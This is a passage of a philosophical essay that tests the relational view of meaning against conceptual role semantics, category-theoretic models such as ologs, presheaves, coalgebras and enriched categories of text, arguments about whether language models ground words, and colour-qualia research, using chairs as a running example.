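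Ned Block, who defends conceptual roles himself, describes a similar symmetry in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). He considers counting only the inferences that define a word, so that "is an animal" counts for "cat" but "can probably purr" does not. "Cat" then has the same role as "dog", much as Chair and Stool occupied matching positions in the furniture category. If we include purring, we have to decide which other beliefs count. Two people who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous presumably mean the same thing by "tiger", but it's less clear whether they do if they disagree about whether tigers are animals. Block proposes replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

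### Short arms and long arms

Block's conceptual roles stop roughly at the skin. They include the inferences and decisions a thought is used in, but not the external objects that cause it. He calls these roles "short-armed" and adds a separate theory of reference. This gives a simple account of Twin Earth, since Oscar's thoughts and his counterpart's share a role but refer to different things because the two men's surroundings differ.

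Gilbert Harman's *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics* (1987) uses roles that extend into the world, which Block calls "long-armed". In a passage that Block quotes, Harman says that a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and that the concept of danger depends partly on how it affects action. On this version, the role of "chair" includes seeing chairs, walking round them and sitting on them.

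Block doubts that long-armed roles avoid the need for a theory of reference. Suppose somebody from Earth lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home that she is surrounded by water. She is perceiving XYZ, which would seem to make her message true, although Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false. Harman therefore says that the role depends on what she *normally* uses the word for. Block can't tell elms from beeches but still refers to elms when he says "elm". Harman explains this by including experts' knowledge in the role. Block replies that such additions turn the outer part of the role into an ordinary theory of reference, in which case the difference between the two versions is "merely verbal".

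The octopus may be more connected to coconuts than it seemed, because it got the word "coconut" from A, who had handled them. Its inability to recognise a coconut may not matter, since Block can't recognise an elm and can still refer to elms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from, much as people refer to Peano without having met him. The survey also cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) disagrees, using the example of "chair" to argue that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

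Inherited reference still depends on people who have handled coconuts. The grounding objection and the long-armed version of the relational view therefore agree more than their supporters usually admit, since both require links between words and things. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but they count it as one optional part of a concept's role. They say the octopus lacks some parts of that role, such as what a coconut looks like.

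The two sides still disagree about a written description of a role, such as a category. A living person sees and sits on a chair made of actual wood and metal, but a category would represent seeing and sitting as two more arrows between labels, like the arrow called "causes". Those arrows would describe Oscar's dealings with the chairs on his planet equally well.

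## Category-theoretic models of everyday knowledge

Category theorists answer the objection that a web of morphisms is only syntax by putting the syntax in one category and the things it describes in another, then connecting the two with a functor. Researchers have used this and related methods to describe families, genes, companies and moving balls. In every case somebody has to supply the connection, which raises the question of how much of the meaning of a word like "chair" depends on that step.

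### Theories and their models

Lawvere (1963), in *Functorial Semantics of Algebraic Theories*, treated a theory as a category and each of its models as a functor from that category, usually to Set. In comments for a 2004 reprint, he explained that the basic operation in any logical theory is substitution, replacing a variable in one expression with another expression, and that substitution is a form of composition.

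In *Introduction to Categorical Logic*, Awodey and Bauer (2024) construct a category for any theory that consists of operations and equations. Suppose a theory has one operation, f, and one equation, f(f(x)) = x. The objects of its category are lists of variables. A morphism from a list of m variables to a list of n variables consists of n expressions in the m variables, and two morphisms are equal if the theory proves their expressions equal. The one-variable list [x] has only two morphisms to itself, x and f(x), because f(f(x)) equals x.

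A model sends [x] to a set M, a list of two variables to the set of pairs of elements of M, and so on. It sends f to a function from M to M that is its own inverse. Eight chairs along the two sides of a dining table are a model if f takes each chair to the one opposite. Four pairs of shoes are another model if f takes each shoe to its partner.

This construction removes arbitrary choices of wording from a theory. Mathematicians usually define groups with a unit, a multiplication and an inverse, but they can also use the unit, an operation called double division and one long equation. Both definitions produce the same category up to isomorphism, so Awodey and Bauer prefer the category to either list of axioms as an account of what a group is. A defender of the relational view should like this result, because the category is what remains of the concept when we ignore how it is written down.

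A functor into Set doesn't determine what the symbols refer to. Suppose a model consists of a set M and a function f from M to itself that undoes itself, and let r match M one to one with another set N. Newman's construction gives N the function r∘f∘r⁻¹, which also undoes itself, so N is a model too. Lawvere pointed out that the structure-preserving maps between models are exactly the natural transformations, so r is a natural isomorphism between the two functors. For example, if f swaps opposite chairs and r sends each opposite pair to a pair of matching shoes, the chairs and the shoes are isomorphic models.

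An interpretation in this sense can be built entirely from the theory's own symbols. Every theory has a model inside its own category, in which each operation symbol stands for itself, and Awodey and Bauer prove that this model satisfies exactly the equations that follow from the axioms. In an abstract for Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), a meeting meant to bring applied category theory to problems in AI safety, Evan Patterson credits categorical logic with "blurring the traditional boundary between syntax and semantics". A theory can therefore have a semantics without any connection to real objects such as furniture.

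Lawvere also wrote that we can relate two things only if they belong to a common category, and that we may first have to move them into one. Before a functor can have the chairs in a dining room as its target, somebody has to describe them as a set with a function on it, which means deciding what counts as one chair and which chair is opposite which.

### Ologs

*Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011) presents a version of this method designed for people who are not mathematicians. An olog, short for "ontology log", is a category whose objects and arrows have English labels. Each object is a box that represents a type of thing, and its label starts with "a" or "an". Each arrow represents a function, so every example of the first type must have exactly one result in the second, and the labels of the two boxes and the arrow must read as a sentence. Whoever writes an olog can also declare a fact, which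 means that two paths between the same boxes always give the same result. For example, Spivak and Kent declare that a person's female parent is that person's mother.

Here is an olog for an office in which every chair has a tag with its owner's name:

```
           carries                  names
a chair  ----------->  a name tag  -------->  a person
   |                                             ^
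   +---------------- is owned by ----------------+
```

The author declares that the upper and lower paths agree, so the tag on a chair always names the chair's owner. She can then record instances:

| a chair | carries | is owned by |
|---|---|---|
| the one by the window | tag 1 | Ann |
| the one by the door | tag 2 | Ann |
| the one with a cracked leg | tag 3 | Bob |

A second table lists the name on each tag. Together, the tables define a functor from the olog to Set that takes each box to a set of instances and each arrow to a column. The declared fact that both paths from a chair lead to the same person helps check the data. If somebody prints Ann's name on tag 3, the two paths from the chair with the cracked leg end at different people, and the tables no longer form a functor.

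Now delete the labels. What remains is three boxes, three arrows and the fact that two paths agree. Spivak and Kent's own example of how to read an arrow is "a book has as first author a person", and books fit the unlabelled olog just as well as chairs do:

| In the office | In a library |
|---|---|
| a chair | a book |
| a name tag | a title page |
| a person | a person |
| carries | has |
| names | names first |
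| is owned by | has as first author |

If Ann wrote two books and Bob wrote one, the instances match too. Keeping the label "a person" would not settle which relation is meant, because the remaining boxes and arrows could still describe either ownership or authorship.

Spivak and Kent say that the labels in their diagrams indicate the intended meaning of the boxes and arrows. Their rules require each box to represent a distinction that the person drawing the diagram can recognise and whose instances someone can document. One box contains pairs of a person and a cat that the person has petted, and the person drawing the diagram adds a pair each time she sees this happen. The box's connection to cats therefore comes from her ability to recognise them.

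An olog separates the three senses of "meaning". The arrows show how a type relates to other types, the table lists some of the things the type currently refers to, and readers use the label to classify new cases. The label works only for someone who already understands English. Spivak and Kent say that declared facts can "ground" an idea such as "a truck weighs more than a car" in more basic types, but those types are also labelled boxes, like the entries in Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

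They also warn that an olog records its author's view of the world. If an author links every marriage to a man and a woman, and a reader knows of marriages between two women, Spivak and Kent describe this as a discrepancy between world-views, not a fault in the olog. Their rules are meant to keep an olog structurally sound, not to ensure that it "correctly reflects reality". *Ologisms* (2017) repeats this distinction, and *Gene ologs* (2019), which applies the method to biology, acknowledges that one of its own ologs ignores genes with RNA genomes. This limit is sensible for a tool that records what people think, but it means that an olog can pass every formal test and still be wrong about the things it describes.

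The office olog would be wrong about many chairs outside the office, since a chair at the dump may have no owner and a married couple may own one jointly. Spivak and Kent would replace the ownership arrow with a box of pairs, each a chair and a person who owns it, with one arrow from the box to "a chair" and another to "a person". *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations* (2017) instead builds ologs from relations, which allow any number of owners. Both repairs describe ownership more accurately, but they depend on the labels for their meaning as much as the original olog does.

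Spivak and Kent hope that functors between ologs can serve as translations, and they write that once two people have aligned their ologs this way, each knows what the other is talking about. A functor from the office olog to the library olog preserves every arrow and fact, yet one person would be talking about who owns a chair and the other about who wrote a book. In practice, they would notice the mistake as soon as they read the labels or looked at each other's instances.

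### Combinations of features

We can also describe a chair by its features. Jost and Warglien (2024) do this with presheaves in *A mathematical model for cognitive structures and processes underlying innovations*. A presheaf is any functor from C^op to Set, like the one that gave each region its temperature charts. Jost and Warglien repeat the relational reading of the Yoneda lemma but introduce features and their values "to bring content into the picture".

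Jost and Warglien use a category whose objects are sets of features, with an arrow from V to W whenever W contains every feature in V. The presheaf P assigns to each set of features the combinations of values those features can take together. Dropping the features that are not in V turns a possible combination for W into a possible combination for V, which gives a function from P(W) to P(V). A global section is a permitted choice of value for every feature at once. Jost and Warglien use sections to describe wines, for example. Premium wines score high on price, complexity and ageing quality, budget wines score low on all three, and no successful strategy mixes the two.

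In one of their smaller examples, a firm can be large or small and have many or few levels of management, but a small firm can't have many levels. Similarly, a furniture shop might sell seats with or without backs and with or without armrests, where every seat with armrests also has a back.

| Firms | Seats in the shop | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| large, many levels | back, armrests | yes |
| large, few levels | back, no armrests | yes |
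| small, few levels | no back, no armrests | yes |
| small, many levels | no back, armrests | no |

The two presheaves are the same apart from the names, so a person who knew only the structure could not tell a stool from a small firm with few levels of management.

Unlike an inventory of chairs, a presheaf covers combinations that nobody has built yet, and it can represent how new ones become possible. Jost and Warglien's main example is Apple's iMovie software. A camcorder's small screen ruled out quick editing. When they merge the presheaf for camcorders with the one for personal computers, the screen can be large, so a section appears that includes both home video and quick editing.

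Someone who knows about screens still has to supply the list of permitted combinations. Between 1914 and 1916, Henry Ford worked with Thomas Edison to develop an affordable electric car, but gave up because batteries could not combine the necessary size, weight and power. The presheaf for cars had no section with that combination in 1916. It has one today only because people built better batteries and somebody then revised the list. A designer must likewise decide whether a low rail counts as a back before entering a value for that feature. The features also describe kinds better than individuals. Jost and Warglien note that enough features will single out a country, but two chairs of the same make can have the same value for every feature on the shop's list.

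### Arrows that start in the world

The models so far map a pattern into sets of things. Erik Jenner's *abstractions as morphisms between co algebras* reverses the direction and starts with the world. Let W be the set of possible states of the world and M the set of states of somebody's mental model. A function t from W to W takes each state to the next one, and a function a from W to M discards the details that the model doesn't track. The abstraction a is good if there is a function m from M to M such that

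a∘t = m∘a.

This is the commuting square of Wentworth's pot of water, with the world in place of the pot.

An example from Jenner's earlier post, *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, shows that this condition excludes some models. Somebody draws red, green and blue balls from an urn, and we track only the number of blue balls drawn multiplied by the number of red ones. If the product is 4, there may have been four blue balls and one red, and another blue ball would make the product 5. Or there may have been two of each, and another blue ball would make it 6. So we can't always predict the next product from the current one, even if we know the colour of the next ball. Tracking the number of balls of each colour solves the problem.

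Jenner uses coalgebras to extend the square to other kinds of prediction. Let F be a functor from Set to Set. A coalgebra of F is a function c from a set X to F(X), and an algebra is a function in the other direction. A morphism from a coalgebra c on W to a coalgebra d on M is a function a from W to M that satisfies F(a)∘c = d∘a. The choice of F determines what the abstraction has to preserve:

| F(X) | What c gives for each state | What the abstraction must let us work out |
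|---|---|---|
| X itself | the next state | the next state of the model |
| all sets of members of X | the possible next states | the possible next states of the model |
| all probability distributions on X | the chance of each next state | the chance of each next state of the model |
| a fixed set of labels | a label | the same label |

Algebras cover operations with several inputs, such as addition.

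The last row of the table covers a program that sorts photographs into "chair" and "not a chair". A good abstraction may discard the colour of the wallpaper but must keep whatever affects the label. The function c, which gives each photograph its correct label, is given at the start. We can use Jenner's condition to work out which details of a photograph matter once somebody has decided which photographs show chairs, but not to make that decision.

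The condition is also easy to satisfy with a useless model. If M has only one state, both sides of the equation always give that state. Jenner admits this and adds that a model must also represent whatever its user is trying to achieve, so a robot that has to catch a ball needs to track whether it has caught it. Wentworth faced a similar difficulty in *What is Abstraction?*, where he defined an abstract model as one that keeps only the information needed to answer a given set of queries. He noticed that if we can choose the queries to suit the model, anything is an abstraction of anything. He hoped that some large sets of queries all need roughly the same information, as questions about the pressure and volume of a gas do. A one-state model would fail under Wentworth's approach, which Jenner describes as stricter than his own because the model must predict the world's next state and not only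 its own.

Even so, Jenner's diagram represents a connection to the world that an olog lacks. He explains that the arrow from W to M combines two steps, from the world to the robot's observations and from the observations to its model. If the robot has a working camera, a particular state of its model occurs when a chair is in front of it, whatever that state is called. Harman wanted to include this kind of connection in a concept's role. In the diagram itself, however, W is just another set, as it was in Floridi and colleagues' diagram of experience.

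Jenner's earlier post also considers how to translate one model into another. Suppose an AI system has a model with states A and a rule m_A that predicts the next state, while a person has a model with states H and a rule m_H. We want a function τ from A to H that tells the person what the system knows. Scott Viteri proposed a condition that involves only the two models, τ∘m_A = m_H∘τ. Jenner objects that τ could satisfy this condition by describing an imaginary world that is easy for the person to predict and has nothing to do with the actual one. The functor from the office olog to the library olog fails for much the same reason.

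Jenner's remedy is to put the world back in. If a is now the function from W to A, he requires

τ∘a∘t = m_H∘τ∘a,

so that what the person predicts from one report matches the next report. But this equation also has bad solutions. Suppose H includes an empty room in which nothing ever changes. If τ reports the empty room whatever the system knows, the person's predictions never fail. We could exclude this translation by insisting that the person can tell from the reports whether she is getting what she wants, but somebody would first have to define what she wants in terms of the actual world. Jenner himself doubts that simple extensions of his framework will produce the right translation, and thinks that some important structure is missing.

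### Abstractions as natural transformations

The commenter whose remark about the Poisson equation puzzled Wentworth also began with the world. The commenter proposed mapping one part of the world onto a simpler model while preserving its rules, then finding other parts that map onto the same model, as gravity, electrostatics and fluid flow do. In this proposal, the abstraction is a natural transformation between these maps.

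As stated, the proposal doesn't quite fit the definition of a natural transformation, which relates two functors with the same source. Maps from different parts of the world have different sources. The working version of the Poisson example used the equation's two-object shape as the common source, which fixed the mathematical problem but meant that the diagram no longer included the world.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give a precise version for causal models, which describe how some variables affect others and what would happen if somebody changed them. They compare a detailed low-level model with a simpler high-level one by means of queries, such as "what happens to Y if we set X?" Let Q_L be a low-level query and Q_H the matching high-level one. The maps τ_X and τ_Y turn detailed inputs and outputs into simpler ones, and the abstraction is consistent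 if

Q_H∘τ_X = τ_Y∘Q_L.

Suppose the low-level model predicts whether a chair breaks from the weight of the person sitting on it and the weight of the bag on her lap. The high-level model uses only the total load, so τ_X adds the two weights and τ_Y leaves the outcome unchanged. The equation holds if breaking depends only on the total. If a heavy bag on the lap strains the chair more than the same weight in the person's body, the equation fails, and "load" is too coarse a concept for predicting when chairs break.

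A single high-level action can correspond to many low-level ones. For example, we can set the load to 90 kilograms with an 80-kilogram person and a 10-kilogram bag, or with a 90-kilogram person and no bag. Lorenz and Tull therefore map low-level queries to high-level ones for specific actions like these. They map high-level queries to low-level ones for the general question of what happens when we set the load, and they argue that this second kind of abstraction is more fundamental. Englberger and Dhami had independently defined causal abstractions as natural transformations in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), and Lorenz and Tull say that this definition, after a correction, is a special case of theirs.

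These tests of a concept are better than an olog's because they involve what would happen if somebody intervened, but they still compare one model with another. At the Topos Institute meeting, Valeria de Paiva said that the title left open the question "what are these abstractions of?" Researchers trying to explain a neural network can answer exactly, because the low-level model is the network itself, and they can change its internal values and see what happens. In most sciences, as Lorenz and Tull point out, the low-level model only approximates a true one that nobody has access to. The same is true of the chair, and nobody can learn about an actual chair from its low-level model until somebody has weighed the bag and sat down.

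## Category-theoretic models of meaning in text

A person has to draw every arrow in an olog. A language model can supply relations among expressions without this manual work, because it learns from a large body of text how likely each word is to come next. Several researchers have described these expressions and their relations as a category, and some propose that an expression's meaning is its place in that category.

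### Probabilities in place of arrows

*An enriched category theory of language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) begins with the idea that somebody who knew every expression containing "red" would understand the word. We could record these expressions in a category with an arrow from each expression to every longer one that contains it. But this category would treat "red firetruck" and "red idea" alike. People write the first much more often, and Bradley and colleagues think this difference in frequency contributes to the meaning of "red".

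They therefore use an enriched category, in which the link between two objects is a value instead of a set of morphisms. Here the value is π(y|x), the probability that the expression y extends the expression x. In their illustration, the link from "red" to "red firetruck" is 0.02, the link to "red idea" is 0.00001, and the link to "blue sky" is 0 because "blue sky" doesn't contain "red". The link from any expression to itself is 1, which takes the place of the identity morphism. Composition becomes the condition that

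π(y|x) · π(z|y) ≤ π(z|x).

Bradley and colleagues didn't construct these probabilities explicitly. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, do so with a language model's next-word probabilities. They let a text grow only at its end, and multiply the probabilities of the words added. (Real models add tokens, which can be parts of words.)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that "creaked" follows "the chair" with probability 0.03, "resigned" follows it with probability 0.02, and "loudly" follows "the chair creaked" with probability 0.2.

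| From | the chair | the chair creaked | the chair creaked loudly | the chair resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the chair | 1 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| the chair creaked | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| the chair creaked loudly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the chair resigned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value 0.006 is 0.03 × 0.2. Each row is a phrase's profile of continuations, and Bradley and colleagues propose that this profile is the phrase's meaning. The profile is the enriched version of a hom-functor, except that it records links out of the phrase instead of into it.

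They also prove an enriched Yoneda lemma about how profiles relate to each other. To find the link from the profile of x to the profile of y, we divide each value in y's profile by the matching value in x's and take the smallest result, counting division by zero and any result above 1 as 1. By the lemma, the link is always π(x|y). For example, if x is "the chair creaked" and y is "the chair", the four results are 1, 0.03, 0.03 and 1, so the link is 0.03, the probability that "the chair" continues with "creaked".

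The lemma is less useful for comparing phrases that mean the same thing. Suppose the same words follow "the sofa" and "the couch", with the same probabilities. Neither phrase extends the other, so the link between their profiles is 0 in both directions. Every text in one profile begins with "the sofa" and every text in the other begins with "the couch", so the profiles have no texts in common. To discover that the phrases are synonyms, we have to remove the opening words and compare what follows, a step the lemma doesn't supply. Bradley and Vigneaux cite 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues to support reading the profiles as meanings. Such evidence is necessary because the lemma holds for any probabilities, including the ones I invented.

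The profiles represent context well. The row for "the chair" covers both a piece of furniture and a person who runs meetings, and each added word narrows the possibilities. But a version of Putnam's exchange of cats and cherries applies here too, because a code that replaces "chair" with "wasp" and every other word with a different one would leave all the links unchanged.

### An implication about words

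Bradley and colleagues also combine profiles in ways that resemble logic. They suggest forming a gender-neutral pronoun by joining the profiles of "he" and "she" with an operation that works like "or". They also define implication. In the version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue".

This implication is about texts, and it easily fails. Writing "the red stripe of the French flag has faded" makes it false without changing the flag's colours. The probabilistic version is just as strict, because one such text with nonzero probability reduces the implication's value to zero. Writers often leave out what everyone knows, so a rule about which words must occur together can fail even when the corresponding rule about things holds.

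Bradley and Vigneaux define the distance from a text x to a text y as −ln π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that x continues to y, so likely continuations are close. They calculate the "magnitude" of this space, a number that generalises the size of a set. The magnitude depends on how uncertain the next word is after each text under the model. Its derivative at one setting of the distance scale is a sum of these uncertainties, measured as Shannon entropy. Putting the texts into code also leaves the magnitude unchanged.

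### Supplying the grammar or the worlds

Bradley and colleagues don't give their category a grammar, because language models learn to write grammatical sentences without one. DisCoCat, a framework that Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark presented in 2010, does use a grammar, which combines word vectors derived from a corpus into the meaning of a sentence. Bradley and colleagues say that DisCoCat builds the meaning of long texts from their parts, while their own method derives the meaning of short texts from the longer ones that contain them.

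A grammar can explain why "the carpenter repaired the chair" and "the chair repaired the carpenter" mean different things although they contain the same words. But it can only combine the information already in the word vectors. If the vector for "chair" records how people use the word in a corpus, the vector for the whole sentence is also built from facts about usage.

In *Constraining Meaning*, a conference talk on work in progress, Schmidt (2025) adds rules about how particular kinds of word behave. If Yoda and a storm trooper both punch Anakin, they punch the same thing, but if both believe that Anakin is a Sith, they may not believe the same thing, since only Yoda knows that Anakin is Darth Vader. Schmidt represents this difference by putting separate constraints on the morphisms for "punch" and "believe". Another constraint requires that whatever somebody knows is true. These constraints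 capture inferences that English speakers would recognise, and Schmidt can state them without listing everything that anyone has punched or believed.

Schmidt cites the Yoneda lemma for the idea that an object's relations define it, and also uses it to translate between this approach and possible-worlds semantics, where the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. For the translation, Schmidt applies the lemma to a functor that assigns a set of worlds to each object in the category.

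This use of the lemma is correct, but somebody has to choose F first. The lemma holds for every functor from the category to Set, including one that assigns the wrong worlds to "Anakin is a Sith". To choose the right one, we must already know in which worlds the sentence is true.

### What a perfect model could do

In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) asks what a foundation model could do if it perfectly learned the relations between its inputs. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on one general task and then apply to many others. The training task, or "pretext task", might be to predict the next word or to recognise that two altered images come from the same photograph. Yuan uses the pretext task to define a category C of inputs and the relations between them.

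The ideal model solves the pretext task perfectly. A fixed procedure can take its internal representations of two inputs X and Y and recover all the morphisms from X to Y. The representation of X therefore encodes the hom-functor C(X,-). Yuan doesn't require the model to contain any information that isn't in the category C.

Yuan defines a new task as a functor T from C to Set, with T(X) as the correct output for input X. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and looks for a prompt P to give it along with X. In Yuan's framework, the model can use P and X only to recover the morphisms from P to X, so its output is C(P,X). Prompt tuning can therefore solve T if and only if T is representable, meaning that it is isomorphic to C(P,-) for some P.

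The furniture category, whose arrows mean "is a kind of", illustrates the limitation. If the task is to give the same one-element answer for every input, a suitable prompt would need exactly one arrow to each of Chair, Stool, Seat and Furniture. No object has arrows to both Chair and Stool, so no prompt will work.

Developers can solve this task by fine-tuning, which here means training a second network on labelled examples with the first model's representations as its input. By the Yoneda lemma, the elements of T(X) correspond to the natural transformations from C(X,-) to T. The representation of X encodes C(X,-), so it contains everything about X that the second network needs to compute T(X). Yuan concludes that fine-tuning can in principle solve every task in this framework, given enough data and computing power and a second network that learns perfectly. Yuan calls this a "raw upper bound"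 because developers usually fine-tune with a small network.

Prompting fails in the furniture example partly because the model can do so little with a prompt. A real chatbot can answer "yes" to every question if we tell it to. Yuan treats language models in a separate theorem because they read the prompt and the input as a single text. In that theorem, a prompt solves a task if and only if the model, given the prompt and each input, produces the continuations the task requires. This is close to the definition of a prompt that works, so it doesn't help us predict which tasks can be solved by prompting.

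### The assumptions behind Yuan's theorems

The result about fine-tuning depends heavily on what counts as a task. If a model represents photographs of two chairs identically, Yuan's category contains a single object for both, and no functor on that category can give them different outputs. So "every task" excludes tasks that need information the pretext task didn't preserve. Yuan's example is a model that learns to tell whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The pretext task guarantees only that the model learns about rotations, so we can't conclude that a prompt will make it recognise what is in the picture.

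Yuan also assumes that the relations are consistent and free of noise. The framework treats two breeds of husky as different objects even when their photographs look alike, and it leaves blurry photographs to a later stage. This idealisation is reasonable for studying structure, but it assumes that the boundaries between the breeds are already settled. The labels for fine-tuning can also add facts about the world that the model lacked. If people who sat on some chairs label them "sturdy" or "weak", the second network learns from their experience as well as from C.

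Another of Yuan's theorems concerns models that connect text to images, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on millions of captioned images. Yuan uses the theorem to explain how such a model can represent an "avocado chair" that was not in its training data. The theorem assumes a functor from descriptions to images that preserves every relation exactly. It also assumes that the model has learned to match each description's representation to that of the right image.

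"Each description" includes descriptions the model never saw during training. The theorem therefore assumes that the model handles the avocado chair correctly, and concludes that the relations between descriptions also hold between the images. Whether training on captioned pictures produces such a match is an empirical question. If it does, the link between the word "chair" and pictures of chairs comes from the pairing of captions with pictures, which is not part of either category.

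### The human route and the machine route

Floridi and colleagues use category theory to argue for a more sceptical view, that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using texts whose words people have already connected to the world. In their category, the objects are sets and the morphisms are relations, which can link one item to several others. Relations therefore suit questions that people can phrase in several ways and sentences with several readings.

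Their human route (reading texts) and their machine route (prompting a model) each lead from a person's situation, h, to a set of propositions. A proposition here is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The machine route is sound for h if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that the model gives only propositions that an idealised reader could have obtained from reliable texts. Anything else is a hallucination. For example, if the texts list light, carbon dioxide and water as the inputs of photosynthesis, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, and "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination.

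Soundness in this sense differs from truth. A model that repeats a falsehood from the accepted texts is still sound. If the accepted texts are the payment company Klarna's help pages, a model that writes correct Python code is unsound, because those pages contain nothing about programming. A refusal to answer is always sound because it gives the empty set, which is a subset of every set.

The formalism is useful for ambiguous prompts. Suppose two people ask "How do we replace the chair?", one because a leg has broken and the other because the head of their committee has resigned. Floridi and colleagues show that the safe propositions are those in the intersection of the two people's P_human sets. This intersection excludes advice about glue and advice about elections, so the model should probably ask which kind of chair the person means.

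### What the experience arrow proves

Floridi and colleagues write that their diagram "formally" shows the model's lack of grounding, because the machine route never includes the experience arrow, which goes from people to the world. But the human route, which goes from the person to texts and then to propositions, doesn't include it either. If leaving out the arrow proved that a route was ungrounded, someone who learned about Paris from an encyclopedia would lack grounding too.

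Floridi and colleagues can reply that the encyclopedia's authors had experience of the world and that its reader has some too. That is true, but people bring that experience to the diagram. Deleting the experience arrow leaves the two routes, the definition of a hallucination and the result about ambiguous prompts unchanged. It removes only a short proposition about when an output counts as knowledge, which explicitly mentions experience. Floridi and colleagues say in a footnote that the arrow's role is mainly conceptual.

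The mathematics also allows other arrows from the model to the world. The category of relations has relations between any two sets, and the paper's own diagram already contains a path from the model's outputs to propositions and then to worlds. The paper discounts this path because a person does the interpreting. Somebody who thinks that a robot perceives chairs could add an arrow labeled "robot's experience", and no theorem in the paper would rule it out.

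Floridi and colleagues would reject that arrow, because they count camera images and sensor readings as more content, like text. They argue that a robot processes representations, whereas people have direct experience. But Harnad's account of human grounding also begins with representations, which are copies of the pattern a horse casts on the eye. We therefore need an argument for why a pattern on the eye can help ground a word when a pattern in a camera can't. Floridi and colleagues offer several, including arguments from the way people handle objects and from their responsibility to other speakers for what they say. These arguments may be right, but they don't depend on the diagram.

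The same is true of their claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The definition specifies what counts as a hallucination, but it doesn't prove that every model must produce one. A model that refused every question would never hallucinate, and the diagram also allows a more helpful model to stay within the human set. Whether real models can do so depends on their training and the texts.

Floridi and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their formalism only restates intuitive ideas, and answer that it makes the debate clearer and is easy to extend. This defence is convincing for the distinction between an output and its interpretation, which people often blur when they talk about chatbots. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the diagram demonstrates a lack of grounding, because Floridi and colleagues assume that lack when they reserve the label "experience" for people.

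They also concede that a model's outputs may be "grounded but not by the LLM". That may be enough for somebody who only wants a written sentence about chairs to refer to chairs, because it doesn't matter to them who connected the words to the objects. It matters more when a designer makes something that no text has described and somebody has to decide whether it is a chair.

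## Colour experience as a test of the relational view

The relational view is easier to test on colours than on most concepts, because sighted people experience colours as well as having words for them, and psychologists can ask them how alike two colours look. A group of researchers based mainly in Japan and Australia is testing the view this way, starting from the Yoneda lemma. They want to describe the structure of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

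### Experiences as objects

Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, begin with the difficulty of defining an experience. When we try to say what red looks like, we usually compare it with something else, such as the wine on the table. They propose describing each experience by its relations to all the others, and cite the Yoneda lemma as justification.

In their example, the objects are the experiences of seeing a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine. One experience has an arrow to another if the two look "nearly indistinguishable" in colour. This category has at most one arrow from each object to each object, and every arrow is an isomorphism, because if the sunset looks like the crayon then the crayon looks like the sunset.

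Tsuchiya and Saigo use functors to compare people. Ms X finds all three colours nearly indistinguishable, while Mr Y can tell them apart. There are 27 functors from his category to hers, because each of his three objects can go to any of hers. Only three functors go from her category to his, and each sends all her objects to one of his. The functors show that he makes finer distinctions, but many of the 27 match his sunset with her wine.

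Tsuchiya and Saigo apply the lemma to Edward Adelson's checker-shadow picture, in which two squares of the same grey look very different because one seems to lie in shadow. The square in shadow looks like a certain neighbour and the other doesn't, so their arrows differ and the two are not isomorphic. They predict that the two squares will look the same if we remove whatever makes their arrows differ. With the neighbouring squares painted white, Saigo saw no difference between the two, but Tsuchiya still saw a small one.

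Tsuchiya and Saigo admit that the lemma is never surprising when there is at most one arrow between objects. The view of square A from everywhere includes the view from A itself, so square B can match it only if there is an arrow between A and B, meaning somebody has already compared the two squares and found them nearly indistinguishable. They hope to use the lemma where direct comparison is difficult, such as comparing red at the centre of our gaze with red at the edge, but the lemma requires that very comparison. Researchers could compare both reds with many other colours instead, but whether those colours are enough is an empirical question.

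### Do similarity judgements compose?

Tsuchiya and Saigo think it is clear that their arrows compose, so that if the sunset looks like the crayon and the crayon looks like the wine, the sunset looks like the wine. But a long row of cards can run from red to green with each card nearly indistinguishable from the next. Composition then requires an arrow from the first card to the last, so either the cards don't form a category or red and green are isomorphic. A later paper, *An adjunction hypothesis between qualia and reports*, uses "indistinguishably similar" as the relation, but this helps little because two differences too small to notice can add up to one that we notice.

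For this problem, Tsuchiya and Saigo recommend enriched categories, in which the link between two experiences can be a degree of similarity. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, also allow morphisms to stand for similarity ratings. Let d(A,B) be the rated difference between A and B. The conditions for identities and composition become

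d(A,A) = 0 and d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C).

The row of cards is no longer a problem, since many small differences can add up to a large one. The enriched Yoneda lemma also has a simple form here. The largest value of d(X,B) − d(X,A) over all colours X is d(A,B). The composition condition prevents any value from exceeding d(A,B), and choosing A as X gives d(A,B).

People's ratings don't have to satisfy these conditions. Suppose somebody rates the difference between red and orange as 1, between orange and yellow as 1, and between red and yellow as 4. Yellow is then 3 further from red than orange is, although the direct rating between orange and yellow is only 1, so the lemma fails. We could fix this by replacing each rating with the smallest total along any chain of colours between the pair, which would reduce the 4 to 2. The category would then describe our adjusted numbers instead of what the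 person reported.

### Matching 93 colours without their names

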